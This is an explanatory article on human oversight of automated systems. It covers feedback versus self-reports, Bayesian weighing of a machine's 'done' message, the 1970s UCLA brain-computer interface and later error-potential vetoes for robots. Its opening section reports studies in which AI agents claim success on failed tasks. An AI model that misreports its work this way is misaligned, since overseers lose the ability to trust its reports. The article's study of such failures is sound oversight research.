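# Human oversight of automated systems: feedback, and who verifies what a machine has done

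## How a person knows what a machine has done

Human oversight of an automated system means directing a machine, following what it does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Pilots oversee autopilots, control-room staff oversee chemical plants and reactors, and programmers now oversee AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The person in charge, the operator, rarely sees the action itself. The operator sees a lamp, a gauge, a log or a message, which very often comes from the same machine whose action is in doubt.

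A garage door illustrates the difficulty. Suppose its remote control has a button marked "close" and a green lamp that lights whenever someone presses the button. Most evenings the door closes as expected. One evening the motor jams. The owner presses the button from the hall, the lamp lights, and the door stays open all night. The lamp still works, but it is wired to the button and doesn't detect the door's position.

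### Command and state

A command is what the owner tells the machine to do, in this case "close". The state is the door's actual condition, which may be open, shut or stuck halfway. An indication is any lamp, display, message or log from which a person infers the state. The green lamp depends only on the command, but the owner takes it to show the state.

The owner and the door together form what engineers call a control loop. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, lists its parts: a desired state, a means of moving the system towards it, and a comparison of the actual state with the desired one, so that a mismatch leads to a further correction. The owner gives the command, checks whether the door has shut, and presses again if it hasn't. Feedback is the information about the result that returns to whoever is in control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener,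 in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), defined it as control of a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance", and by that definition the green lamp gives no feedback. In Wiener's example, the outer door of a lift should unlock only when the lift is there. If it unlocked because somebody had sent the lift, and the lift had been held up, a passenger could step into an empty shaft.

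Wiener also wrote that whoever gives an order needs messages back to show that it "is understood and has been obeyed". Those are separate facts, and a lamp that lit when the motor unit received the radio signal would show only that the order had arrived, not whether the door had moved. The same problem occurs in software. In one trial in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an AI agent submitted a request to return an Amazon order. The researchers had arranged for the network to send back a forged success response, and the agent ended the run as finished without checking the order's status.

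Home automation software can display either the state a device reports or the state it was commanded to enter. Home Assistant's *MQTT Cover*, a manual page for a program that runs domestic devices, describes both options for garage doors, blinds and shutters that exchange messages with the program. If the owner has set up a channel on which the door sends its position, the display changes only when a message arrives there. Otherwise, the program runs in "optimistic mode" and changes the displayed state immediately after every command. An owner can force optimistic mode even on a door with a sensor. One reason to do so, according to the manual, is that Google's voice assistant often queries the state right after a command, and the true answer may arrive too late.

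A user on the program's forum described this problem with a window blind in the thread *MQTT cover with unknown state (always)*. After the user clicked "open", the program showed the blind as open and would then accept only "close". If someone in the family then closed the blind with its ordinary remote control, the program would still show it as open, so the user could not open it from there.

Now suppose the owner fits a switch at the bottom of the track, and the lamp lights when the door presses on it. This is a great improvement because the lamp now depends on the door's state. But it is still a self-report, an indication that comes from the same system whose action it describes. The switch shares a power supply and a circuit board with the motor, and if it sticks, the lamp will stay lit when the door is open. An independent check tests the state without relying on that system or sharing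 its faults. For example, the owner could look out of the window. A second lamp on the same switch would not be an independent check, wherever it was placed, and a camera on the same home network would be only partly independent.

Designers of industrial controls have taken self-reports further than the makers of garage doors. Rockwell Automation's *Process Valve (PVLV)*, a control block for factory valves, compares the command with the switches at the two ends of the valve's travel. It raises one alarm if the valve has not left its old position within a set time and another if the valve has left but not arrived. It also signals a switch failure when the switches indicate that the valve is at neither end and not moving. This check catches faults that make the readings contradict each other, but it would miss a pair of readings that is false but consistent. In the control room, AVEVA's *Valve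 Status by Color symbol component* shows a valve's requested and actual status in separate colours on one symbol, so an operator can see when they disagree.

### From operating to supervising

Someone who pulls a garage door down by hand can tell it has closed without an indicator light, because they feel its weight and hear it hit the floor. When a motor closes the door, they lose this feedback. Norman thinks this loss, more than automation itself, causes accidents with automated systems.

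The person is left with supervisory control, which the National Academies describe as a person trying to carry out a task while a computer mediates the process at some point. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes this job in process plants as monitoring the automatic system and calling for help or taking over when it fails. She doubted that people can do the monitoring, because vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system has stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

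Bainbridge's other, more fundamental objection is that if the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge argued from earlier studies and ran no new experiment, though the point about speed needs little experimental support.

People often describe these roles by where the person stands in relation to "the loop", and they do not all mean the same thing. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, were a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, and found fundamental differences even among themselves. They settled on definitions with two ingredients, physical control and monitoring:

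- A driver in the loop controls the car and monitors the driving situation.
- A driver on the loop does not control the car but still monitors the situation.
- A driver out of the loop does not monitor it, whether or not the driver has hold of the wheel.

An owner who holds down the garage door button and watches the door is in the loop. An owner who watches while a timer closes the door is on the loop. An owner who is asleep upstairs, or who holds the button while reading a phone, is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues treat these as regions on a continuum, with no sharp borders.

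Other writers use the same terms to describe how a system is designed. In *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, "out of the loop" describes a system that runs without human input or oversight in real time. IEEE's *Human In The Loop* covers any process with a person embedded in it to supply judgement, validation or correction. A clerk who approves three hundred automated decisions an hour without reading them is in the loop by that definition, but would be out of it by the test that Merat and colleagues apply to drivers. *Principles into Practice* warns that many who use these terms never define which loop they mean. The driving definitions are more useful for questions of oversight because they depend on what the person is following, not on where the organisation has placed a person.

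Under Section 1211.14 of the US federal safety standard for garage-door operators, a door that closes unattended may try once more after a safety device has stopped and reversed it. After two attempts, the system must suspend unattended operation until somebody gives a new command from another control, such as a keypad or a wall button.

"The operator had no feedback" can mean that the operator got no signal, a false signal, or a true signal too late, and each problem needs a different repair. A door control with no lamp needs one. If the lamp shows only that the button was pressed, it needs to be rewired to show what the door did, and neither more lamps nor better training would help. A lamp of this kind, which showed the command sent to a relief valve rather than the valve's position, misled the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. If a sensor correctly reports that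 the door has come down on a bicycle, but the owner is at work across town and can do nothing about it, the door should be built to reverse by itself when it meets an obstacle.

Timing is easy to overlook. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns that people may not understand what a fast machine has done until long after it has finished, when their criticism no longer matters. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take over doesn't have that time. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

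### What a report is worth

An operator can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate exactly how much to believe a signal. Suppose an AI agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and ends every task with the message "done". An operator who reads the message should still put the chance that the task is finished at 80%, the same as before reading it.

Now suppose that the message appears after 95% of successes and 30% of failures. Out of 100 tasks, 80 succeed and 76 of those produce "done"; 20 fail and 6 of those produce it too. The operator sees 82 messages, of which 76 are true:

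P(success | "done") = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.76 / 0.82 ≈ 0.93

Seeing the message raises the chance that the task succeeded from 80% to about 93%. Its absence is stronger evidence and lowers the chance to 22%, since only 4 of the 18 tasks that end without it succeeded.

The message appears after 95% of successes and 30% of failures. Only the ratio of these rates, about 3.2, affects the odds of success, multiplying them from 4 to 1 to nearly 13 to 1. A report is informative only to the extent that its likelihood depends on whether the task succeeded. The green lamp lights equally often whether the door is shut or jammed, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged.

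Some AI agents report success almost regardless of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, and Advani excluded them from the analysis because their entries carried no information. In *CURA* (2026), 64 of 71 failed runs by agents operating a computer ended with a claim of completion. Even if every successful run also ended with that claim, the claim would be only 1.11 times (71/64) as likely after a success as after a failure, and it would raise an 80% chance of success to about 82%.

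Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, supply both rates. They had nine AI models build and extend software in long chains of steps and graded each step with tests that were mostly hidden from the models. The final message declared the step complete, with no shortcoming named, in 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed. That is a ratio of 1.4. Overall 65% of steps failed, and among steps with such a message 57% still did. The models differed a good deal. For Claude Opus 5.5 the message cut the chance of failure from 43% to 26%, for Grok 4.7 only from 86% to 82%. (An AI model sorted the messages, without seeing the grades; on a second pass it gave the same label about 94% of the time.)

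The starting odds also matter. With the ratio of 3.2 from the worked example, an agent's report of "done" would raise a 35% chance of success to only 63%. An operator who has learned to trust "done" on easy work will trust it too much on hard work, even if the agent reports in the same way.

A second check can help, but it has to be independent of the machine's own message. Suppose a test passes 95% of successes and 30% of failures, the same rates as the message. If its mistakes are independent of the message's mistakes, a "done" and a pass together raise the chance of success from 93% to nearly 98%. If the test is wrong on exactly the same tasks as the message, the chance stays at 93%. Zeng and colleagues found that the tests an agent wrote for its own code relied on its own reading of the specification, so when that reading was wrong, the tests confirmed the mistake. The passing runs differed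 mainly in that they checked against something outside the agent's expectations, such as a public test suite or the behaviour of the original program.

Sometimes an outside check takes very little work. *Experience Rot* (2026) followed agents that worked from out-of-date experience of their software tools. Among runs that wrote a change in the old way, 183 of the 184 that did not read the result back failed, while 94 of the 97 that did read it back succeeded. The agents were not assigned to read back or not, so some of the difference may have other causes, but these are unlikely to explain much of a gap that wide. The closing messages would not have helped a person detect the failures, since across the experiments with complete documentation 347 of 348 failed runs ended by reporting the task as done.

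There are four things to ask about any machine under human oversight: what the person saw, what produced that signal, who could have checked it against the facts, and how much effort the check would have taken. In the garage door example, the owner saw a green lamp, which the button's own circuit lit. Anyone in sight of the door could have checked, and doing so would have taken a walk to the window.

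## The UCLA brain-computer interface of the 1970s and its verification step

In the mid-1970s, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built a brain-computer interface, which takes commands from the electrical activity of a person's brain. The computer has to infer each command from a faint and noisy signal, so it can correctly carry out a command the person never gave. Someone who presses a garage door's "close" button may be unsure whether the door has closed, but knows which command the button stands for. To catch wrongly inferred commands, the group designed a step in which the computer would examine the person's brain activity again after each action for a sign that it had guessed wrong.

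### What Vidal and ARPA wanted

The computer scientist Jacques Vidal led the group. In *Toward Direct Brain-Computer Communication* (1973), he asked whether brain signals could carry information between people and computers, or control "such external apparatus as prosthetic devices or spaceships" (quoted in Leuthardt, Roland and Ray, *Neuroprosthetics*). According to UCLA Samueli's *Cerebral connections* (2019), the paper coined the term "brain-computer interface". A later review, *Considerations and discussions on the clear definition and definite scope*, describes Vidal's use of the term as covering any computer-based system that produced detailed information on brain function.

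The signals come from the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of small voltages on the scalp. A flash of light or a brief sound adds a wave lasting up to half a second, called an evoked response. The brain's background activity largely hides this wave, so researchers usually repeated the flash many times and averaged the recordings until the background cancelled out. A person steering a machine can't wait for an average, so Vidal's group tried to recognise the response to a single flash. Vidal (1977), in *Real-time detection of brain events in EEG*, reported that a computer could do this with "surprising reliability", at least in some situations. Vidal (1974), in *Biocybernetic Control in Man-Machine Interaction*, wanted evoked responses "to complement overt behavior", such as using keys and levers, when a person and a machine made decisions together.

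The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for the work. Its Biocybernetics Program began in fiscal year 1974. Daly, the program manager, explained the reasoning in a closing report at the end of the decade, *Close Coupled Man Machine Systems Research*. A machine can fill any number of displays with data at almost no extra cost, but the operator can answer only through a few slow channels, such as the hands and the voice, and using one tends to interfere with the others. Most computing research tried to take functions away from operators. The program started from the presumption that, however far this went, "the operator will not be eliminated", so success would still depend on how well operator and machine communicated.

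ARPA funded many attempts to increase the flow of information between people and computers. A Harvard group worked on a silent typewriter that would read tiny muscle signals in the fingers and thumb, and the Stanford Research Institute tried to infer words from the EEG of people who were thinking them. ARPA also wanted machines that could monitor their operators for fatigue, lapses of attention and changes of mood, and a naval laboratory in San Diego tried to predict when a tired operator's performance would decline.

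The UCLA group listed more specific uses for the interface. It could help a pilot in combat, who may have no hand free or be unable to move one under high acceleration, or a person with a disability, who may have no working hand. In an emergency, a brain signal might also arrive sooner than a button press.

### Two models of one world

Vidal, Buck and colleagues (1976), in a later report also called *Biocybernetic Control in Man-Machine Interaction*, describe the arrangement in terms of a master, a robot and a world. The master is the human operator. The robot is the machine, such as an aircraft or a computerised command system. The world is everything outside them that affects the task, such as a battlefield or a path through deep space.

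The robot measures the world with sensors and sorts the measurements into classes that its designers fixed in advance. The human master sees some of the same readings on an instrument panel, along with whatever is directly visible, and interprets them using a memory that is less precise than the machine's but more adaptable. Master and robot therefore "operate on different models" of the same world. Vidal and colleagues saw this as an advantage. They wanted people to make decisions at a suitable level of abstraction and leave as much of the rest as possible to automatic control.

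It also causes trouble, which they discuss less. A command may be sensible according to the master's model but absurd according to the robot's, and then one model has to take precedence. Part of the master's picture also comes from the robot's sensors, so a faulty sensor could mislead them both, and their agreement would not prove that either was right.

The laboratory version avoided this last problem because the same computer system simulated both the robot and the world. The robot was a "mouse" in a maze on a screen. Its position was by definition its position on the screen, and it had no motor to jam, so the display could not misreport its state as a garage door's lamp can. The computer could still misinterpret a command. It always carried out the command as interpreted, and people learned what that interpretation was by watching where the mouse went.

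### One cycle of the maze

The mouse started in the middle of the maze, and the exit was in the lower left corner. The shortest route used up, down, left and right equally often, so a computer that favoured one direction would have gained nothing by it. The mouse stopped at marked decision points and waited there for a command. Each command went through the same cycle:

1. A beep sounded and small lamps lit up to mark the corners of a diamond-shaped area in front of the person.
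2. The person had 0.8 seconds to choose a direction by looking at the top, bottom, left or right corner.
3. A strobe lamp flashed for about 30 microseconds and lit a red checkerboard that filled the diamond.
4. The computer recorded the brain's response to the flash and classified it as one of the four commands.
5. The mouse moved on the screen.
6. In the "verify" phase, the computer would record the brain's response to the move.

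The method depends on where the checkerboard falls on the retina. When a person looks at the top corner, the pattern falls in the lower half of the visual field, and the flash produces an early positive voltage at the back of the head. Looking at the bottom corner puts the pattern in the upper half and makes the voltage negative. Looking at the right corner puts the pattern on the left, which the right side of the brain processes, so the response is large at the right-hand electrode.

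The computer first recorded a block of trials as examples of these responses. It then picked out the moments and electrodes at which the voltages best separated the four commands, and derived a rule for classifying new responses. It could update the rule after each further block.

The system therefore detected where people were looking. McFarland and Wolpaw, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces For Communication and Control*, consider this a scientific and clinical weakness, since users still needed their eye muscles. It also matters for oversight, because people don't always intend to select what they look at. A person who happened to be looking at the left corner when the strobe fired would have sent "left".

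Blinks and tense muscles produce voltages several times larger than the brain's response. The computer monitored one channel for these voltages and discarded the trials in which they appeared. A red light on a separate panel then came on to alert the person. Without the light, a person whose mouse stayed still could not tell whether the computer had discarded the signal or the signal had been unclear. The light also gave people a chance to learn to blink at a better moment.

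### The verify phase

When the mouse moved, the person could see at once whether it had gone the right way, but nobody else could, because only the person knew the intended direction. To correct a mistake, the person had to send the opposite command in a later cycle, through the same unreliable channel. If the computer misread one command in four, it would also misread about one correction in four.

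In the verify phase, Vidal and colleagues planned to have the computer classify the brain's response to the sight of the moving mouse as a confirmation or a rejection. A rejection could cancel the last command, as a veto, or change the computer's bias in the next cycle. If the person blinked at the wrong moment, the verification would end in "no decision". The computer would learn to read these responses as it had learned the commands, from blocks of recorded examples.

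The group had not built the verification step when it wrote the report. A note on the diagram of the cycle reads "Interpret function not implemented at present", and a more detailed diagram marks the same part "To be implemented". Participants saw the mouse move, but the computer did not use their reactions, and the result tables give scores only for the commands.

UCLA probably never built the verification step. Daly describes the project as an effort to determine which colour had stimulated a person and on which part of the retina, and lists several of its later papers, but does not mention the step. Neither do McFarland and Wolpaw when they describe the maze.

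One likely reason is that the verify response would have been harder to read than the commands. A command depended on which part of the retina the flash had reached, and this affects the early, sensory part of the brain's response. But a move to the left looks the same whether or not the person wanted it, so to verify the move, the computer would have needed a response that depended on what it meant to the person. UCLA concentrated on the early part of the evoked response. Vidal had noted in 1974 that only this part seemed tied to the stimulus, while later parts seemed related to perception and meaning.

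Another laboratory in the same program, at the University of Illinois, was studying a more promising signal called the P300. This wave appears about 300 milliseconds after an event, and Daly describes it as a response to surprising events that matter to the task. A mouse turning the wrong way seems to be such an event. Later researchers learned to detect brain responses to errors, now called error potentials, and used them to correct machines.

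The check would have been only partly independent of the command. Both would have used the same electrodes and amplifiers, so a loose electrode could have spoiled both. But the check would have measured a new response to the mouse's move, which the person would have compared with an intention that the computer could not observe. Analysing the original signal again would not have added that information. The check would also have depended on the person's attention, since somebody who looked away from the mouse would have had no reaction to record.

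### Making no decision

Without a verify step, the main protection against a misread command was to let the computer do nothing. For each flash, the computer used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of the four commands. It multiplied each command's prior probability, assigned before the signal arrived, by a measure of how well the signal fitted earlier examples of that command, then scaled the four products to add up to 1. It chose the command with the highest resulting (posterior) probability, but only if that probability exceeded a threshold. Otherwise it put the trial in a "default" category and made no decision. It could also leave such trials out when it updated its classification rule, so that odd signals would not distort the rule.

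The group reported results at thresholds of 0.60 and 0.25. With four commands, a threshold of 0.25 effectively turns off the protection because four probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.25.

In one person's best run of 40 trials, the threshold set aside trials that the computer was more likely to get wrong. At a threshold of 0.60, the computer left 10 trials undecided and got 25 of the other 30 right, or about 83%. At 0.25, it decided all 40 and got 30 right, so it would have got only 5 of the 10 undecided trials right.

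Whether this helps the person depends on how much harm a mistake does. If one further move can undo a wrong one, a move that is right with probability *p* makes progress with probability *p* and loses the same amount with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth making whenever *p* is above 0.5. On those 10 trials the person would have gained nothing on average from letting the mouse move. A threshold of 0.60 is slightly cautious for a maze but much too low for a command to release a weapon.

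### Dumb, smart and blind mice

The computer used the prior probabilities to help decide what the person had meant. Vidal and colleagues offered the experimenter three versions, named after the intelligence of the mouse.

The dumb mouse gave each direction a prior of 1/4 regardless of its surroundings, so only the brain signal affected the choice of direction. The smart mouse gave directions blocked by walls a prior of 0 and divided the probability equally among the open ones.

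Suppose that a signal fits "up" best but a wall blocks the way up. With the fits scaled to add up to 1, the two mice arrive at different answers:

| | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of the signal | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Dumb mouse: prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dumb mouse: posterior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Smart mouse: prior | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
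| Smart mouse: posterior | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

At a threshold of 0.25, the dumb mouse runs into the wall and the smart mouse moves down. At 0.60, both wait. When the smart mouse moves down, the computer has overridden the best reading of the signal. This is usually reasonable, since people rarely want to hit a wall. But the person sees only the mouse going down, whether the computer misread the signal or read it correctly and overrode it.

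The threshold does not reliably catch this. Suppose the signal is very clear, with fits of 0.90 for up, 0.08 for down and 0.01 each for left and right. A prior of 0 removes "up" altogether. The computer then rescales the other three, which gives "down" a probability of 0.08/0.10 = 0.80. The mouse moves down even at the stricter threshold, although the signal clearly meant "up". In a simulated maze the computer's map of the walls is always correct, so the person has made a mistake, but an aircraft's map could be out of date, and then the pilot might be right. A small prior instead of 0 would let a strong enough signal override the map, and a warning that the signal and the prior disagreed would at least show the pilot why the aircraft had not obeyed.

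The blind mouse applied to a mode in which the mouse kept moving until it hit a wall. Continuing in the same direction was then pointless, so it got a prior probability of 0. Turning back got a prior equal to the probability that the computer had misread the previous command, and the two sideways turns shared the rest equally. If the computer had been 90% sure of the last command, turning back got 0.10 and each sideways turn got 0.45. If it had been only 60% sure, turning back got 0.40 and each sideways turn got 0.30.

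This did part of what the group intended the verify message to do, because it made a probable mistake easier to undo. But the computer estimated the chance of a mistake from its confidence in its own reading, so the estimate was a self-report and helped least when the computer was confidently wrong. After a misreading made with 95% confidence, turning back would have a prior of 0.05 and each sideways turn 0.475, so the signal would have to fit "turn back" more than 9.5 times as well as a sideways turn for the computer to choose it. A verify message from the person's brain could have signaled the mistake despite the computer's confidence.

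### How well it worked

Seven people took part, in eleven sessions of about two hours. The fairest measure of the brain signal is the dumb mouse, since the computer's knowledge of the maze added nothing to it. Here is one of the best online runs from each person at the 0.60 threshold, where guessing would give 25%:

| Subject code | Correct, among decided trials | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 97% | 5% |
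| JJV | 94% | 12.5% |
| EAH | 85% | 32.5% |
| EAO | 83% | 25% |
| MDB | 77% | 11% |
| SAG | 75% | 40% |
| SDO | 66% | 12.5% |

The two columns need to be read together, because SAG's 75% leaves out the 16 of 40 commands on which the computer did nothing. The computer got 18 of the others right and 6 wrong. These are best runs, and typical ones were somewhat worse. JJV's runs with the dumb mouse averaged 91%. Subject SAD took part in four of the eleven sessions and produced the two highest scores, so listing results by session would make the system look better than listing them by person.

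Vidal and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings with a better choice of voltage samples. Across the eleven sessions, the computer then got about 83% of decided trials right and left about 11% undecided. This is closer to what a new user might have expected. However, McFarland and Wolpaw warn that offline results may not carry over to live use, where people's brain signals change in response to what the machine does.

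The group tested its classification rules on new trials as well as on the trials used to derive them. In one session, a rule derived from only 40 trials classified all 40 correctly, so it would have looked perfect without this check, but it got just 74% of new trials right. A rule derived from 200 trials classified 96% of those trials and 95% of new ones correctly.

The smart mouse greatly raised some people's scores. When the computer had to decide every trial, MDB averaged 64.5% with the dumb mouse and 89% with the smart one. SAD, whose signals were clearer, scored about 93% with either mouse in one session at the stricter threshold. The group did not design these runs as a controlled comparison, and practice may explain some of MDB's gain, but a large part of it probably came from the computer's map of the walls. A bystander who saw MDB steer the smart mouse to the exit would have overestimated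 how much of the steering came from MDB's brain, a problem that has returned with modern shared control.

Vidal and colleagues described the loop as running at "nearly operational performance levels" and considered the first phase finished. That assessment was fair for a choice among four directions in a shielded room, where a wrong turn wasted a few seconds. They had shown that a computer could recognise a command from a single brain response, and that people could watch the result and use it to steer.

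The program never reached a cockpit or a control room. ARPA had planned five years of work, but only the Illinois project received support throughout. A contractor, Science Applications, joined late to look for promising military uses and to try the techniques on sorting messages. Daly called a working closed loop in a realistic environment the program's "major unfulfilled objective". Budget cuts had left nobody able to carry out a realistic test. Daly also thought it would have cost far more than laboratory work and taught researchers too little to justify the expense.

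## Brain error signals used to check a machine's actions

In 1976, the UCLA group designed a verification step but probably never built it. The step needed a brain response that depends on whether a person accepts what a machine has just done. Researchers later found one, the error potential, which is a change in scalp voltage that usually occurs within half a second of a person perceiving a mistake. It takes no training or deliberate effort, so a computer could in principle detect a supervisor's objection before the supervisor moves a hand.

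### From people's own mistakes to a machine's

Psychologists have studied error potentials since the late 1980s, at first in people who had made the mistakes themselves. Ferrez and Millán (2008), in *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction*, summarise the early findings. Someone who presses the wrong key in a hurry produces a negative voltage about 80 milliseconds later, then a larger positive one. Someone who learns from a display that a choice was wrong produces a negative dip about 250 milliseconds after the display changes, as does someone who watches another person make a mistake. The signal most probably comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain.

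Schalk and colleagues (2000), in *EEG-based communication*, looked for the signal in people using a brain-computer interface. The participants had learned to move a cursor to targets on a screen by changing the strength of certain brain rhythms. After a wrong selection, a positive voltage appeared at the top of the head and peaked at about 180 milliseconds. They suggested that a computer could use this voltage to cancel wrong selections without taking any extra time.

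A wrong selection in that system could be the person's fault or the computer's, and people can misjudge which. Ferrez and Millán (2005) removed this ambiguity in *You Are Wrong!* by having three volunteers press a left or right key to send a simulated robot to one side of a room. The computer moved the robot the wrong way 20% of the time. These mistakes were the machine's, since the volunteers had pressed the correct key, but on average their brains still produced an error response.

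The 2008 study repeated this with five volunteers, who steered a cursor to a target two or three steps away. The computer waited a second after each key press before moving the cursor, so that signals from the hand movement would not overlap with the brain's reaction to the move. A wrong move produced a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a negative one at 250, a positive one at 320 and a broad negative one at 450.

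Any rare event produces waves at about these times, so Ferrez and Millán tested whether the signal was only surprise by also running the task with half of all moves wrong. The same peaks appeared, slightly smaller. Hand movements remain a problem in newer work. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), participants pressed a button on error trials but not on correct ones, so part of the difference in brain signals may come from the press.

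### Detecting the signal in a single trial

Like the UCLA maze, a veto has to work from a single response, and the background activity is often several times larger than the error potential's few microvolts. The 2008 study detected it in these steps:

1. The computer subtracts the average voltage across all 64 electrodes, which removes activity common to the whole scalp.
2. It keeps only slow changes, between 1 and 10 cycles per second, because error potentials are slow.
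3. It cuts out the half second from 150 to 650 milliseconds after the cursor moves.
4. It keeps two electrodes on the midline of the head and takes 32 voltages from each, which gives 64 numbers.
5. It compares these numbers with typical "correct" and "error" patterns from earlier recordings, calculates a probability for each, and chooses the likelier one.

Using patterns from recordings up to three months old, the computer recognised 83.5% of correct moves and 79.2% of wrong ones. Being able to reuse old recordings is useful because collecting new ones is tedious. In *Single Trial Recognition of Error-Related Potentials During Observation of Robot Operation* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010), four people watched a real robot arm. The recognition rates were similar, but accuracy levelled off only after about 35 minutes of recordings from each person.

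Pressing a key takes little concentration, so Ferrez and Millán, in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interaction*, tested whether the error signal still appears when people are busy giving commands with their brains. Six people with no experience of such interfaces imagined moving a hand or a foot to send a cursor left or right. The computer looked for the command in brain activity from the second before each move, and for the reaction in the activity just after it. It recognised 73.1% of the commands, 81.8% of the correct moves and 76.2% of the wrong ones. One set of electrodes could therefore supply both the command and the check on it. The experiment did not test this in real time, though. The cursor was set to go the wrong way on 20% of steps, whatever people imagined, and the computer analysed the recordings afterwards.

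### What a veto buys

Ferrez and Millán proposed in 2005 that the interface first show the person the command it has decoded, such as "turn left". If an error potential follows, the interface drops the command and the robot continues with the previous one. Otherwise the robot turns left.

Suppose the decoder misreads 20% of commands and the veto works at the 2008 rates. Of 100 commands, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The veto lets through 83.5% of the right ones, about 67, and 20.8% of the wrong ones, about 4. The robot therefore executes 71 commands, 94% of which are right. The veto cancels the other 29, of which 13, nearly half, were right.

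An older way to get this accuracy is to ask for every command twice and act only if the two readings agree. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, both readings of a two-way choice are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so again 94% of executed commands are right. But Ferrez and Millán point out that giving every command twice takes much more mental effort. The error potential achieves the same accuracy with one command and a reaction the person would have had anyway.

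To weigh accuracy against lost commands, they used the bit rate, a measure of how much information gets through per attempt. For a choice between two commands it is

B = P × [1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

where P is the share of commands that the machine executes and q is the share of those that are right. Without a veto, P is 1 and a decoder that is 80% right delivers 0.28 bits per command. With the veto, P is 0.71, q is 0.94 and B rises to 0.48, a gain of about 73%. Ferrez and Millán had calculated almost the same average gain, 72%, from their three volunteers' recordings in 2005. They did not run the veto live.

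The gain depends heavily on how bad the decoder was to begin with. The table applies the formula to four decoders, on the assumption that the veto's own recognition rates stay the same:

| Commands decoded wrongly | Executed commands that are right | Commands cancelled | Cancelled commands that were right | Change in bit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 35% | 33% | +196% |
| 20% | 94% | 29% | 45% | +73% |
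| 5% | 98.7% | 20% | 80% | +1% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 17% | 95% | −12% |

As the decoder improves, the veto has fewer mistakes to catch but still cancels about one good command in six. If the decoder is wrong 1% of the time, 95% of the cancellations are false alarms, and the person would do better without the veto unless a wrong command is dangerous. Brain-computer interfaces that read signals through the skull make enough mistakes to benefit from the veto, but if it were used on a factory robot that errs once in a thousand movements, false alarms would cause most of its stops.

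When there are only two options, the interface could also reverse a rejected command instead of dropping it, but this is usually no better. Reversal improves accuracy only if a rejected command is more likely to be wrong than right. With a 20% error rate, reversal would correct 16 wrong commands and spoil 13 right ones out of every 100, raising accuracy only from 80% to about 83%. In the 2005 calculation, reversal raised the average bit rate by 14% but lowered one volunteer's by 32%.

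### Observers who corrected a robot

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston University tested reversing a real robot's choice. They seated people half a metre from a robot called Baxter, between two possible targets. A lamp showed the person which target was correct. Baxter then chose one at random, with a 70% chance of being right, and began to move its arm sideways. The computer recorded 0.8 seconds of EEG and decided within another 10 to 30 milliseconds whether the person had perceived a mistake. If so, Baxter switched to the other target.

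This was a closed loop in which people watched a physical machine, their brain signals changed what it did, and they saw the change. None of them had trained for the task, and the computer started with only 50 trials from each person.

However, it did not work well as a means of correction. In an offline analysis of four people's sessions, following the computer's output would have led Baxter to the right target in 64% of trials. Baxter's own random choice was right in 70%, so the robot would have done better without a supervisor. If the computer was right 64% of the time whether Baxter had chosen rightly or wrongly, then in 100 trials it would have corrected 19 of the 30 wrong choices but reversed 25 of the 70 right ones. Live performance was even worse because the computer had less data to learn from.

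The group had set the detector to favour catching mistakes over avoiding false alarms, reasoning that a missed mistake could injure someone. That setting makes sense for a robot that stops when the detector signals a mistake, but much less sense for one that swerves to the other target.

In the closed loop, when Baxter misread a person's reaction, for example by abandoning the right target, the person's brain produced a second error potential, on average about twice as large as the first. In offline tests the computer judged this second reaction correctly in 74% of trials overall, and in 87% of those in which Baxter had started towards the right target. The system could not yet read these reactions live. Stephanie Gil, one of the researchers, expected accuracy above 90% once it could, according to MIT News' *Brain-controlled robots*.

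In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues, 2018), Baxter moved a power drill towards one of three marks on a mock aircraft body. If the computer detected an error potential, the robot stopped instead of switching automatically, and the person flicked a wrist left or right to move the selection to the correct mark. Electrodes on the forearm detected the gesture. If the computer missed the error potential, the person could still interrupt with a gesture at any time.

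Seven untrained people took part, and the computer had learned only from other people's signals. Baxter's first choice was right in 69.5% of trials and its final choice in 97.3%. Trials took 8.2 seconds longer on average when an error potential stopped the robot and the person then chose a new target, and 5.6 seconds longer when the person interrupted with a gesture alone. In both cases the robot waited 3.5 seconds after the last gesture before moving on.

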